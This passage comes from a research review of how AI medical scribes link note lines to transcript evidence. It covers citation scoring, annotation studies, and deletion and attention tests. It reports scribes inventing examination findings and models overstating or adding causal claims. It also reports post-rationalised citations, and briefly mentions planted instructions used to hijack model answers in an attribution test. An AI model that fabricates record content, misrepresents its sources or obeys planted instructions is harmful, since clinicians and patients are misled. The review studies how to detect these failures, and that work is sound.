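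It remains as strong for judgements such as N3. Once the doctor signs the note, the attribution of the cough to the drug becomes hers. No highlight can tell her whether she made that judgement herself. She can ask herself, but after reading the line she may adopt a conclusion she had not reached. Ursin and Salloch (2026), in *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents*, suggest that a scribe should prompt physicians to confirm or refine key assessments rather than fill them in automatically. The doctor would then have to make the judgement before it entered the note.

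Validation can show how often an AI scribe makes mistakes, but not which lines of a note are wrong. *“Just” accuracy?* describes an argument by London that proven accuracy matters more than explanation, since physicians cannot always explain why a treatment works and this does not harm patients. This is reasonable for a drug, which a doctor prescribes because it helps enough patients in trials, but a clinical note is a record of one visit. If tests showed that a scribe invented an examination finding in one note out of a hundred, the figure would help a hospital decide whether to buy the scribe, but the doctor would still have to check whether N5 was one of the inventions. Cinà and colleagues call the choice between evaluation and explanation a false dichotomy. For notes, the choice between evaluation and access to the source is also a false one, whether or not that access counts as an explanation.

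*Socio-Technical Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* (Elsayed, 2026) recommends that hospitals test an AI documentation tool in their own rooms and with their own vocabulary before using it, then monitor it for problems such as lost negations and wrong drug names. Continued monitoring matters because vendors control updates to the model, so old test results may not apply to the current version. The paper also recommends that clinicians still review at least the medication list, problems, plan and important negative findings before signing a note.

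In the United States, much of this testing may be left to hospitals. Gerke and Simon (2025), in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences*, consider these tools unlikely to count as medical devices under federal law as long as they only transcribe and do not interpret or analyse patient records. N3 is hard to describe as transcription, and Gerke and Simon warn that a tool can introduce distortions when it draws inferences and summarises.

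### What a faithful highlight leaves out

Even if a highlight marked every passage the model relied on, it would show only what the conversation contributed. For N4 it would mark T6, but no passage in the transcript contains the unit. The model may have learned in training that doctors prescribe losartan in milligrams. It may have copied the unit from an earlier prescription in the patient's record, or followed a template that puts "mg" after every dose.

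The line and its highlight would look the same in all three cases, but the scribe's next mistake could be different. Doctors usually prescribe levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, in micrograms. If a doctor said "levothyroxine, fifty", the template would write 50 milligrams, a dose a thousand times too high, but a model that relied on its knowledge of drugs would probably choose the right unit.

N3 depends on outside knowledge in a different way. The drug appears in T3 and the cough in T4, but connecting them requires knowing the drug's class and its side effects, which the model presumably learned in training. A doctor who sees T3 and T4 highlighted will supply these facts from her own knowledge, so the step may look more complete than it is. The highlight also doesn't show whether anything in the model's computation allowed for another cause, such as a cold.

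The rest of the draft raises similar questions:

| Question that the highlight leaves open | Example | Where the answer may lie |
|---|---|---|
| Why did one remark get a line and another none? | The draft has the losartan but not the dizziness | Template headings, an instruction to be brief, training |
| Why did the note become more certain? | "Let's try" became "Start" | A house style for treatment plans, training |
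| Why did two remarks become cause and effect? | "because of cough" in N2 | Patterns in the notes used for training |
| Why does the line have this form? | The reaction is in brackets after the drug in N1 | The clinician's saved preferences, the template |
| Why is there a finding that nobody mentioned? | The clear chest in N5 | The template, an earlier note in the record, training |

A human secretary could answer such questions, though she might be rationalising. Ursin and Salloch argue that an AI scribe is more than a recorder, because it selects and rearranges information and so influences what counts as knowledge about the patient. They also say that current systems lack intentions. The reason for a line in the draft is therefore some combination of the conversation, the instructions, the other data and what the model learned in training, rather than a motive. A faithful highlight identifies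 only what came from the conversation, so it is at most part of a rationale.

Asking the model to write down its reasons would not reliably supply the rest. Jacovi and Goldberg use such explanations, generated by a separate component after the decision, as their example of text that can be plausible but isn't guaranteed to be faithful.

### When the process matters

A doctor about to sign a note usually doesn't need any of this. She knows what she meant by "fifty", and she can delete N5 without knowing where it came from, because she knows she did not examine the patient's chest.

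Some works covered by a systematic review, *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, hold that the need for explanation grows with the consequences of the decision. That seems the wrong test for a note, where it matters more whether the transcript contains the answer to the clinician's question. A mistake about a penicillin allergy could kill the patient, yet the clinician can check for one using only the transcript.

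The highlight on T7 does not show whether the scribe will invent another examination. Ursin and Salloch use the term "hallucinated compliance" for standard sections that a scribe fills in although nobody discussed or performed what they describe. If a chest heading in the template caused N5, every telephone visit with that template is at risk, and removing the heading should help. If the cause was the model's training, the problem could continue without the heading. A hospital could investigate by running the same transcript through the scribe several times with the heading and several times without it. It would learn more from this than from a highlight on T7, and would not need access to the model's internal workings.

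The opposing camps largely agree that explanations may help people evaluate a model. Fok and Weld limit their argument to individual decisions and accept that faithful explanations may help people debug a model or predict how well it will generalise. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, Ghassemi wants people to use explanations for auditing and monitoring.

A developer has to find the stage that failed. The transcript may be wrong, the software may have introduced the error when writing the note, or it may have linked a correct line to the wrong passage. *The regulation of artificial intelligence for health in Brazil* argues that explaining a system's entire process is neither feasible nor necessary, but that explanation is essential when someone has to detect a failure in a specific part. For a scribe, a highlight might suggest where to begin, but the developer would need the audio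 and the transcript, along with the exact prompt, template, record data and model version behind the draft.

Responsibility is harder to settle because the clinician answers legally for the signed note but, as Elsayed notes, the vendor controls the system's design. According to Ursin and Salloch, using a scribe can obscure who accounts for the phrasing, selection or omission of information. Better explanations may not help much. Babic and colleagues, quoted by Health Exec, say that an investigator would have to find and combine a series of partial explanations, and that linking explainability to accountability "may prove to be a red herring". If N5 led to harm, an investigator could compare the saved draft with the signed note to see whether the scribe or the doctor had written the line. The highlight would be relevant to the narrower question of whether the doctor had an easy way to notice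 the error.

Both comparisons depend on what the hospital and the vendor keep. Gerke and Simon point out that destroying a recording protects privacy, but if nobody checked the transcript first, it can leave physicians relying on memory to find errors. Ursin and Salloch propose a "contestability window", a limited period in which people can consult the stored conversation, with the patient's consent, before the system deletes it by default. They acknowledge that keeping the conversation also has risks, since a transcript that differs from the signed note could become evidence in a legal case. Once the conversation is deleted, a highlight has no passage to mark, and a colleague who doubts N5 a year later will have to ask the doctor or the patient.

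## Annotation studies: does the highlighted passage support the statement?

In an annotation study, people or a language model read statements from a note alongside their highlighted passages and judge whether the passages support the statements. The researchers turn these judgements into a score that measures how useful the highlights are for checking a note, not whether the scribe's model used the passages.

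### Scoring a highlight

One way to score a highlight is to compare it with a reference set, meaning the transcript sentences that an annotator has marked as the right sources. Citation precision is the share of highlighted sentences that belong to the reference set. Citation recall is the share of the reference set that the software highlighted. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

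Exact match is 1 if the highlight and the reference set are identical and 0 otherwise.

For N2, "Stopped lisinopril two weeks ago because of cough", the reference set is T3 and T4. If the software highlights only T4, precision is 1, recall is 0.5, F1 is 0.67 and exact match is 0. If it highlights T3, T4 and the irrelevant T6, precision is 0.67, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.80. The higher F1 for the longer highlight is reasonable, since the doctor can ignore T6 but may not think to look for T3.

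Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *DocLens*, an early framework for evaluating medical text, applied citation scores to clinical notes without using a reference set. Let $C$ be the sentences cited for a statement $s$, and let $\Rightarrow$ mean "fully supports". Recall for the statement is 1 if $C\Rightarrow s$ and 0 otherwise. A cited sentence $c$ has a precision of 1 only if

$$C\Rightarrow s\quad\text{and}\quad\bigl(c\Rightarrow s\ \text{ or }\ C\setminus\{c\}\not\Rightarrow s\bigr)$$

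A citation $c$ scores 0 unless all the citations together support the statement and either $c$ supports it alone or the other citations don't support it without $c$. In one example, a note sentence cites turns 21, 22 and 23 of a conversation, but only 21 and 22 are relevant, so turn 23 scores 0.

The two approaches can give very different results for the same highlight:

| Highlight for N2 | Precision and recall against the reference set | Precision and recall in DocLens |
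|---|---|---|
| T4 | 1 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |
| T3, T4 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| T3, T4, T6 | 0.67 and 1 | 0.67 and 1 |

T4 doesn't name the drug, so it cannot fully support N2, and DocLens gives no credit for a highlight that contains only half of the evidence. The other two rows assume a judge who accepts "because of" as a fair reading of T4. With a stricter judge, every DocLens score in the table would be 0.

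DocLens recall also depends on the quality of the note. N5, the invented chest examination, would score 0 whatever the software highlighted, because nothing in the transcript supports it. If the highlights were instead compared with a reference set, the set for N5 would be empty, and highlighting nothing would match it exactly. A low DocLens score can therefore mean bad links, bad text, or both.

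Researchers usually have a language model decide whether one text supports another. Xie and colleagues tested several of these models on pairs of medical sentences with known answers. OpenAI's GPT-4 was right on 91.8% of the pairs with the prompt that worked best overall, and a smaller model trained for this kind of task was right on 81.9%.

### Right links to unsupported sentences

*From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested ClinTrace, the method that picks sources from attention weights, on 1,405 text-only doctor-patient dialogues. The dialogues were summarised by Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, which had extra training on medical data. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then marked the source sentences for every summary sentence, and its choices served as the reference set. The table gives F1 and exact match as percentages.

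| Method | Qwen3-8B: F1 | Qwen3-8B: exact match | HuatuoGPT: F1 | HuatuoGPT: exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinTrace | 88.5 | 60.6 | 94.1 | 58.2 |
| Self-citation | 34.1 | 0.5 | 41.9 | 0.9 |
| Similarity, model's own embeddings | 39.8 | 0.4 | 38.5 | 0.6 |
| Similarity, CLIP embeddings | 37.4 | 0.5 | 33.5 | 0.3 |
| Random choice | 31.0 | 0.4 | 30.3 | 0.6 |

ClinTrace did far better than the other methods, but about 40% of its highlights had at least one sentence too many or too few. Random choice reached an F1 of about 30, probably because the short dialogues offer few sentences to choose from. In a full visit, random highlights would score lower, and finding the right sentence would also be harder.

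The comparison tested attention against weak alternatives. One of them, CLIP, was built to match images with captions. Yan and colleagues used a stronger sentence-embedding model elsewhere in the paper to detect unsupported sentences, but did not include it here. They also did not test a large language model that searches for sources after the summary is finished, which is how Traceable Text and LCDS make their links. The results therefore don't show that attention is better than a good post-hoc search.

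The poor result for self-citation may also be specific to small models. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo, when given instructions but no examples, often omitted citations or put them all at the end, while GPT-4 consistently used the right format. A scribe built on a large model could do much better than the result in the table.

Claude also judged whether the source supported each summary sentence fully, partially or not at all. When ClinTrace had picked exactly the reference sources, 58% of Qwen3-8B's sentences and 63% of HuatuoGPT's were fully supported. When it had picked the wrong sources, the share was 42% for both models. A correct link was only a modest sign that the sentence was fully supported. These figures appear to combine the dialogues with 1,603 radiology reports from the same study.

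However, these percentages are inconsistent with Yan and colleagues' report that 62.2% of all Qwen3-8B's sentences were fully supported, because the overall share must lie between the 58% for correctly linked sentences and the 42% for the rest. The counts for HuatuoGPT allow a more cautious estimate. It produced 1,150 sentences that were not fully supported, and ClinTrace linked 523 of its sentences incorrectly. Even if all 523 were among the 1,150, the other 627 had correct links, so at least a quarter of the 2,477 correctly linked sentences were not fully supported.

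The models in the study made additions similar to "because of" in N2. In one dialogue, a patient came with a cough and the doctor diagnosed diabetes insipidus, a disorder that causes heavy urination. Qwen3-8B wrote that the cough was probably a secondary symptom of the underlying condition, although the doctor never said so. Yan and colleagues warn that a clinician who read this might not investigate the cough further.

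ClinTrace's groundedness score is meant to catch such sentences. Yan and colleagues tested it by estimating the chance that a randomly chosen unsupported sentence scores lower than a randomly chosen supported one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score achieved 0.77 for HuatuoGPT and 0.59 for Qwen3-8B. A simple measure of similarity between the sentence and its source did about as well for HuatuoGPT (0.76) and better for Qwen3-8B (0.70). Withholding the lowest-scoring fifth of HuatuoGPT's sentences raised the fully supported share from 61.7% to 72.6%, but more than a quarter of the remaining sentences were still not fully supported. These results probably overstate somewhat how well the score works, because the researchers tried six ways of calculating it and reported the best one for each model.

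The reference labels are the main weakness of the study. The researchers asked Claude which passages a sentence "draws content or meaning from", which sounds like a question about origin, but Claude saw only the dialogue and the finished sentence. They checked 100 sentences by hand but described the agreement only as consistent with earlier work. Claude supplied both the source labels and the support labels, so one misreading could affect both.

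The dialogues came from online consultation platforms, and recorded visits may be longer and less orderly. Both models are small by current standards. Most of the researchers worked at Oracle Health AI, which has an interest in the method's success.

### An expert check of 159 links

Kambhamettu and colleagues built Traceable Text, a tool for patients, and had clinical informatics fellows review 159 links between its summaries and ten source texts. The fellows judged 129 links (81%) completely correct, found "semantic issues" in 18 (11%) and called 12 (8%) incorrect.

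A "semantic issue" was a slight difference in meaning between the summary and the linked passage. For example, one summary had "sore throat and cough" where the note had "rhinopharyngitis", an inflammation of the nose and throat that often but not always causes both symptoms. Most of the incorrect links came from errors in the summary itself, so no passage could have supported the claim. In other cases, the software linked only one of two relevant sentences, the same mistake as highlighting T4 alone for N2.

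People with medical training made these judgements, so they are more convincing than a language model's labels, but the sample was small. The sources were also written doctors' notes, which already contain medical terms and complete statements. In a conversation, the drug may be mentioned in a question and the other details in the answer, so links from a draft note to a transcript are likely to be harder to get right.

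Expert checking is also slow. The fellows took 10 to 25 minutes to check and correct each summary of about 150 words against a source of about 300 words. At that speed, checking the 1,405 dialogues in the ClinTrace study would take at least 230 hours, which helps explain why researchers use language models as judges.

### Exact quotes that leave something out

A transcript highlight marks words that are in the transcript, so it cannot contain an invented quotation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested how well exact quotations serve as evidence. They gave 14 language models sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and 222 questions that another model wrote from those guidelines. Each model had to answer in two or three sentences and attach a short verbatim quote to every clinical claim.

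The researchers first used text matching to check whether the quotes were in the guidelines, allowing for small formatting differences. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model, then judged whether the quotes supported the claim, given only the question, the claim and its quotes. The table shows results for seven of the models as a percentage of each model's total claims.

| Model | Has a verbatim quote | At least partly supported | Fully supported |
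|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 99.8 | 73.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3 | 31.8 | 13.2 |

Claude Opus 5 quoted the guidelines almost perfectly, but its quotes fully supported little more than a third of its claims and partly supported nearly all the rest. In one partly supported claim, the model recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the quote included the dose and purpose without the week. A reader who saw the matching dose might easily assume that the quote supported the whole claim.

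Additions of this kind made up 347 of Claude Opus 5's 401 shortfalls. In another 40, the model made a recommendation sound stronger than it was in the guideline, much as the draft note turns "Let's try" into "Start". In five, it turned an association into a cause, as N2 does with the cough.

Most of the missing evidence was elsewhere in the guideline sections that the models had read. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash searched those sections for the unsupported details, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. The second figure may be too high, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash also decided what counted as the missing evidence, and the software confirmed only that the words it returned were in the source. Still, the increase suggests that the claims were usually sound and the quotes too narrow. If an AI scribe had the same problem, a doctor could see an inadequate highlight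 for a correct line in the note.

Part of the gap came from the prompt, which had asked for a short passage. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a passage that supported every point of the claim, Claude Opus 5's fully supported share rose to 54.0%, and quotes became about 27% longer across all the models. Long sentences were also harder to support. Among Claude Opus 5's claims with a verbatim quote, the quotes fully supported 59% of those under 25 words but only 28% of those with 35 words or more. The lines of a clinical note are often short, so they should be easier to support.

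Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases without seeing DeepSeek's verdicts and agreed with it on 91% and 89% of them. But when xAI's Grok 4.3 was the judge instead, the share of quoted claims judged fully supported fell from 77% to 64% for GPT-5.4 and from 38% to 30% for Claude Opus 5.

Answering questions from guidelines differs from writing a clinical note. Zhang and colleagues describe their set-up as close to the best case, because they knew that the answers were in the sources. A scribe's model also has to write about things that nobody said aloud, such as N3.

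### What counts as support

Whether T3 and T4 support N3 depends on how much inference the judge allows. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Beyond Literal Summarization*. A language model wrote notes for 100 anonymised visits, and a second model checked the claims in the notes under two sets of instructions. The second model flagged 35.2% of claims on average when it had to flag anything the conversation did not directly state, and 9.1% when it could also accept paraphrases and inferences that a trained clinician would make. Human annotators flagged 10.4%.

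The rule makes a similar difference to the invented draft note:

| Line | Only what was directly stated | Reasonable inference allowed |
|---|---|---|
| N1, penicillin allergy | Supported | Supported |
| N2, stopped because of cough | Flagged for "because of" | Supported |
| N3, cough attributed to ACE inhibitor | Flagged | Supported |
| N4, losartan 50 mg | Flagged for the unit | Supported |
| N5, chest clear | Flagged | Flagged |

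Inference alone does not explain the nearly fourfold drop in the study. For the second check, Vachhani and colleagues also gave the judge medical reference data, had it compare each claim with facts from every section of the note, and told it to flag a claim only as a last resort. Some claims that the first judge rejected involved no inference. It flagged "emesis" because the patient said "vomiting", and lisinopril because the conversation used Zestril, a brand name for the same drug.

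The similar averages for the second judge and the human annotators also don't establish that they flagged the same claims, because two judges can each flag about a tenth of the claims but choose different ones.

In an example visit, a patient has burning stomach pain and has taken ibuprofen nearly every day for six months. The doctor orders a test for ulcer-causing bacteria but never names a diagnosis. The second judge accepted "peptic ulcer disease" as a reasonable inference. It also accepted a line about considering referral to a specialist if the symptoms persisted, because guidelines recommend this, although the doctor never mentioned it. Accepting the referral line seems too lenient, because a plan records what this doctor intends to do for this patient, and another clinician reading the note would believe that she had considered a referral.

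The same example note gives the patient a "15 pack-year history" of smoking. A pack-year is a pack a day for a year, but the patient said only that he had smoked for about fifteen years. A highlight on his remark would look right because the number matches, and a reader could easily miss the assumption that he smoked a pack a day.

The rule also determines which highlights are correct. The software should highlight T3 and T4 as sources if N3 counts as supported, and nothing if N3 counts as unsupported. Its score for links could therefore change even if the note and the highlights stayed the same.

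Abridge's 2025 white paper, *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, uses five levels of support: directly supported, reasonable inference, questionable inference, unmentioned and contradicted. An inference is reasonable if most clinicians would feel confident making it from the transcript alone. For example, a note may mention diabetes when the conversation covered only the diabetes drug metformin and a blood test for long-term sugar levels. Abridge accepts that clinicians may disagree about which inferences are reasonable. It rates the severity of unsupported claims separately, so a wrong dose counts for more than a harmless detail. F1 gives a missing source for a dose the same weight as any other missing source.

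### Abridge's figures for catching errors

The white paper also describes software that looks for unsupported claims in Abridge's first drafts and corrects or deletes them before the clinician sees the note. Abridge says the software catches 97% of unsupported claims, compared with 82% for GPT-4o, on an internal benchmark of more than 10,000 realistic encounters. Some of the unsupported claims in the benchmark are real claims that somebody altered to make them wrong. These errors may be easier or harder to detect than those an AI scribe makes on its own.

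Nobody outside the company can repeat the test without the data, and GPT-4o is now an old model to compare with. The figure should also be reported with a false-alarm rate, because software that flagged every claim would catch 100% of the errors.

More importantly, the 97% figure is about errors in the text, not highlights. In the same paper, Abridge mentions Linked Evidence as a tool for clinicians' own review, but doesn't report how often it leads to the right passage. A draft could have almost no unsupported claims and still have poor links, as the quotes from Claude Opus 5 suggest.

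In an earlier white paper, *Pioneering the Science of AI Evaluation*, Oberst, Liang and Lipton explain that Abridge's auditors use the same highlighting tool as its clinicians, because reading a long transcript to check one sentence takes too much time. A highlight that leaves out part of the evidence could therefore mislead the company's auditors as well as its customers.

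## Interventions on models: did the model use the highlighted phrase?

To find out whether a model used a highlighted phrase, researchers have to change the model's input or internal computation and check whether the output changes.

### A causal definition of faithfulness

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, studied systems that look up documents, answer a question from them and cite them. In their definition, a citation is faithful only if it meets three conditions:

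- The model received the cited document.
- The document supports the statement.
- The document had a causal effect on the statement.

Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Berlin" to the question "What is the capital of Germany?" One document says that Berlin is the capital, and another praises the city's nightlife. Citing the first document is faithful if the model took its answer from it. But the model probably learned the answer in training, so it could answer from memory and then cite the first document because it matches, which they call post-rationalisation. The citation would still be correct, and the reader would see the same text. The model could also cite the nightlife document merely because it contains "Berlin", and that citation would be both unfaithful and incorrect.

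The same could happen in a clinical note. If the doctor had said that lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor, the model might still have taken the drug's class from memory when it wrote N3. A highlight on her remark would then be correct but post-rationalised.

The definition is stricter than a purely causal one because it also requires support. It would rule out a highlight on T7 for N5 even if T7 had led the model to write N5. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls sources that cause a statement "contributive" and sources that support it "corroborative".

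### Planting a phrase in another document

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model Cohere trained to answer with citations. It answered real search queries using five Wikipedia passages for each. Cohere's standard prompt has the model write its answer first without citations and then again with them, which gives it ample opportunity for post-rationalisation.

The researchers took short phrases the model had cited, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin", and added each one to the end of a different passage. They then had the model answer the question again. The added words contained no facts, so a model that cites only what it used should have ignored them.

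| Passage that received the added words | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but had not cited | 57% |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 55% |

Wallat and colleagues conclude that post-rationalisation is probably common, and their abstract puts it at up to 57% of citations. That figure comes from one group of altered passages, so it is not an estimate of how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. The passages in the last two rows were already relevant to the question before anyone altered them, so citing them was not necessarily a mistake. The 12% is more convincing evidence of post-rationalisation, because the model had no other obvious reason to cite a random passage.

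The experiment shows that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage. Even the 12% does not show that the answers came from memory, because the passage with the real evidence was still there, and the model could have used it and cited the planted words as well. Anyone testing an AI scribe could try something similar by adding an unrelated remark containing "penicillin" to the transcript and checking whether the highlight for N1 moves.

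### Deletion tests

If a passage led the model to write a statement, removing the passage should make the statement less likely. ContextCite turns this idea into a score for every passage, in four steps:

1. Split the source text into passages, usually sentences.
2. Make many shortened versions of the text, keeping or deleting each passage at random with equal chances.
3. Give each version to the model and record the probability of the original statement, leaving in place everything the model had written before it.
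4. Fit a simple formula that predicts this probability from the passages that remain.

The formula is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\approx b+\sum_i w_i v_i$$

where $p$ is the probability of the statement, $v_i$ is 1 if passage $i$ remains and 0 if it does not, and $b$ is a constant. The left side is the logit of $p$, which stretches probabilities between 0 and 1 onto an unlimited scale and so suits a sum. The weight $w_i$ is the passage's score. The fitting procedure sets most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few passages. In one example, 32 shortened versions were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

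The same runs can be used for every statement in the note, so a scribe would need to do them only once per note. They would still take about 32 times as much computation as writing the note, although they can run in parallel.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with several other methods on news summaries and on questions about Wikipedia articles. Deleting the passages that ContextCite ranked highest generally lowered the statement's probability at least as much as deleting those chosen by attention weights or text similarity. But Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) point out in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* that such tests tend to favour methods built on the same kind of measurement, as ContextCite is. When they scored methods by whether the chosen passages let a model answer questions correctly, the ranking changed.

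A better check is to plant a cause and see whether the method finds it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in articles to take over the model's answer, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. This is good evidence that deletion scores can find a real cause. But one set had only twenty examples, and an instruction that changes the whole answer should be much easier to trace than the source of "because of" in N2.

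Unlike a search for support, a deletion test could identify T7 as the cause of N5 even though T7 contradicts the note. If T7 caused the line, deleting T7 should make "Chest clear" much less likely. If the probability stayed the same, T7 was probably not the cause.

### A fact that somebody says twice

The penicillin allergy appears in both T2 and T8. Suppose that a model gives these invented probabilities to the word "penicillin" in N1:

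| Lines deleted | Probability of "penicillin" | Prediction of the fitted formula |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| T2 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| T8 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| T2 and T8 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Deleting T2 lowers the probability by only 0.02, and deleting T8 lowers it by 0.01, but deleting both lowers it to 0.05. Either line is enough without the other, so testing one line at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters. The remaining probability could come from the model's general knowledge, since penicillin is a common drug allergy.

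Random deletions avoid this mistake because some versions leave out both lines. Fitting the formula to the four cases, without the adjustment that sets small weights to zero, gives T2 a weight of about 2.6 and T8 about 2.5, so both would get a high score.

The formula still wrongly predicts a clear drop when only one line is missing, as if each line contributed about half of the evidence, when either is enough. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this kind of failure when many passages contain the same information. They suggest holding back some of the shortened versions and checking how well the formula predicts them.

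More repetition makes the problem worse. If the allergy came up twice, a quarter of the versions would leave out both mentions, or about eight in 32. If it came up five times, only one version in 32 would leave out every mention, and more than a third of the time a set of 32 versions would contain none. The test could then miss the source of a fact because the fact was repeated so often. This matters for clinical visits, where doctors often repeat an answer to confirm it and return to it when they explain the plan. A sensible test would group all mentions of the allergy and delete them together.

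Even that would not show which mention the model used, because the word might have come from T2, with T8 having an effect only once T2 was deleted. Deletion shows what the model would have written from a different transcript. When two lines contain the same fact, this doesn't show which one the model used for the original note.

### Other ways a deletion can mislead

Deleting a line can change the meaning of the lines around it. Without T3, the patient's remark "I stopped two weeks ago" comes right after her answer about penicillin, so she seems to have stopped taking penicillin. If N2 became less likely after the deletion, the cause might be this new meaning as well as the missing drug name. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give a similar example, in which deleting a sentence makes "he" refer to a different man.

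A transcript with half its lines missing may also be unlike anything in the model's training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this concern in its definition of faithfulness, which requires scores to predict the effects of interventions of a kind that the model's training covered. By this standard, an ordinary scribe model's output on a badly broken transcript is weak evidence about how it handles a complete one.

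The model's earlier output can also hide a source. ContextCite leaves that output in place, so when it tests N3, the model still has N2, which mentions both lisinopril and the cough. Deleting T3 and T4 might make little difference to N3, even though both facts came from those lines. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) presents a method that also follows influence through the model's earlier output. The method did better than direct attribution in all 40 comparisons on two sets of questions, by 11% on average. A note in which one line builds on another would need a similar method.

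Knowledge from training causes a further difficulty, which Trinh and colleagues tested. To know what the models had learned, they trained three open models further on a collection of cybersecurity texts. They compared the models' attribution scores before and after this extra training, using questions with six passages each, three from the collection and three based on texts outside it.

ContextCite and two other methods that measure changes in probability generally gave lower scores once the model had learned the material. The rankings also changed, agreeing at only 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical. When the researchers adapted four methods to identify which passages the models had learned, the best was right 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

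Trinh and colleagues treat a falling score as an error, because the passage still supports the answer. From a causal point of view, the drop could be correct, since a model that can produce the answer on its own may depend less on the passage. But a low score does not show whether the passage was irrelevant or the model could have answered without it.

A model can also use a passage it doesn't need. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026), classifiers trained to identify an answer's source attributed 87.1% of answers to the supplied text when the model could also have answered from memory. This figure depends on the accuracy of the classifiers, which did worse when the answer appeared word for word in an unrelated passage. Still, it suggests that a small drop after a deletion is weak evidence that the model ignored the deleted text.

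In a clinical note, the effect of prior knowledge should vary from line to line. The model's training data does not include when this patient stopped lisinopril, so a deletion test should work fairly well for "two weeks ago". It should work less well for "ACE inhibitor" or "mg", which a model can easily supply without the transcript.

### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights might indicate whether the model used a phrase, and they take less computation than interventions because the model already produces them as it writes. ClinTrace, for example, averages them to find its source sentences. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether they explain a model's output.

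Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention shows which words were responsible for a prediction, it should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the attention weights should change the prediction. They tested small recurrent networks, an older kind of model that reads text in sequence, mostly on classification tasks. In two of the tasks, the model had to recognise diabetes or the type of anaemia from hospital discharge summaries. On these two tasks, the average correlation between attention and the effect of deleting a word was between 0.38 and 0.44, where 1 means the two measures rank words identically and 0 means no relation.

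Jain and Wallace also found that very different attention weights could give almost the same prediction. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste", but the prediction did not change when other weights emphasised "was" instead. They concluded that highlighting words by their attention weights could mislead readers about what was responsible for the output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a model's attention is learned during training, so substituting different weights for each text afterwards does not create another model with another explanation. They also argued that attention can be an explanation without being the only one. When they forced every weight to be equal, two news classifiers worked almost as well as before, so changing the weights in those classifiers could prove little. The diabetes classifier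 did clearly worse, with its F1 score falling from 0.78 to 0.71.

In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter transferred attention weights to a simpler model that processed each word without its neighbours. For diabetes, the simpler model scored 0.75 with the original weights but only 0.50 with weights from a model they had trained to attend differently, so the two sets were not equally good. For anaemia, it scored 0.93 with either set. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the evidence that attention correlates poorly with other measures, so their reply weakened only half of the case against attention.

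The models in these experiments had a single attention layer and mostly assigned labels, whereas a scribe's model has many layers and writes text. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) still described the debate as "unlikely to be resolved soon". More recently, researchers have asked the narrower question of whether attention can be used to predict the effect of a deletion.

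Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, found that it can, with suitable weighting of the attention heads. Their method, AT2, scores a passage as

$$\text{score}_i=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,a_i^{(\ell,h)}$$

where $a_i^{(\ell,h)}$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to passage $i$, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ says how far to trust that head. Simple averaging gives every head the same $\theta$. AT2 instead learns the values from deletion experiments, using 2,000 texts with 32 deletions each. After that, it needs no deletions for new texts, and it did about as well as methods that make many deletions for every text.

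Simple averaging was less reliable and did quite poorly for Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model. In an example about a football match, averaging gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token, while AT2 picked out the field goals that the answer mentioned. Results also varied by model in ContextCite's earlier tests, where attention came close to deletion scores for Llama-3-8B but not for Phi-3-mini.

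*AttnTrace* (2025), which traces the text responsible for attacks on a model, still describes the average attention to a token as a measure of its overall contribution. The results from AT2 suggest that whether this holds depends on the model. ClinTrace also gives every head the same weight before its vote, so its good agreement with reference labels does not show that its highlights are faithful. A scribe maker could test their faithfulness by deleting the highlighted sentences, or could learn the head weights as AT2 does. AT2 would not solve the problems of repeated facts and prior knowledge, because it learns from deletions, which have the same problems.

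### Looking inside a model that cites its sources

Activation patching intervenes on the model's computation instead of its input. Researchers run a model on two prompts that differ in one important respect and save the numbers it computes along the way, called activations. They then copy some activations from one run into the other. If this moves the output towards that of the run they copied from, the copied activations contain information that affects the output.

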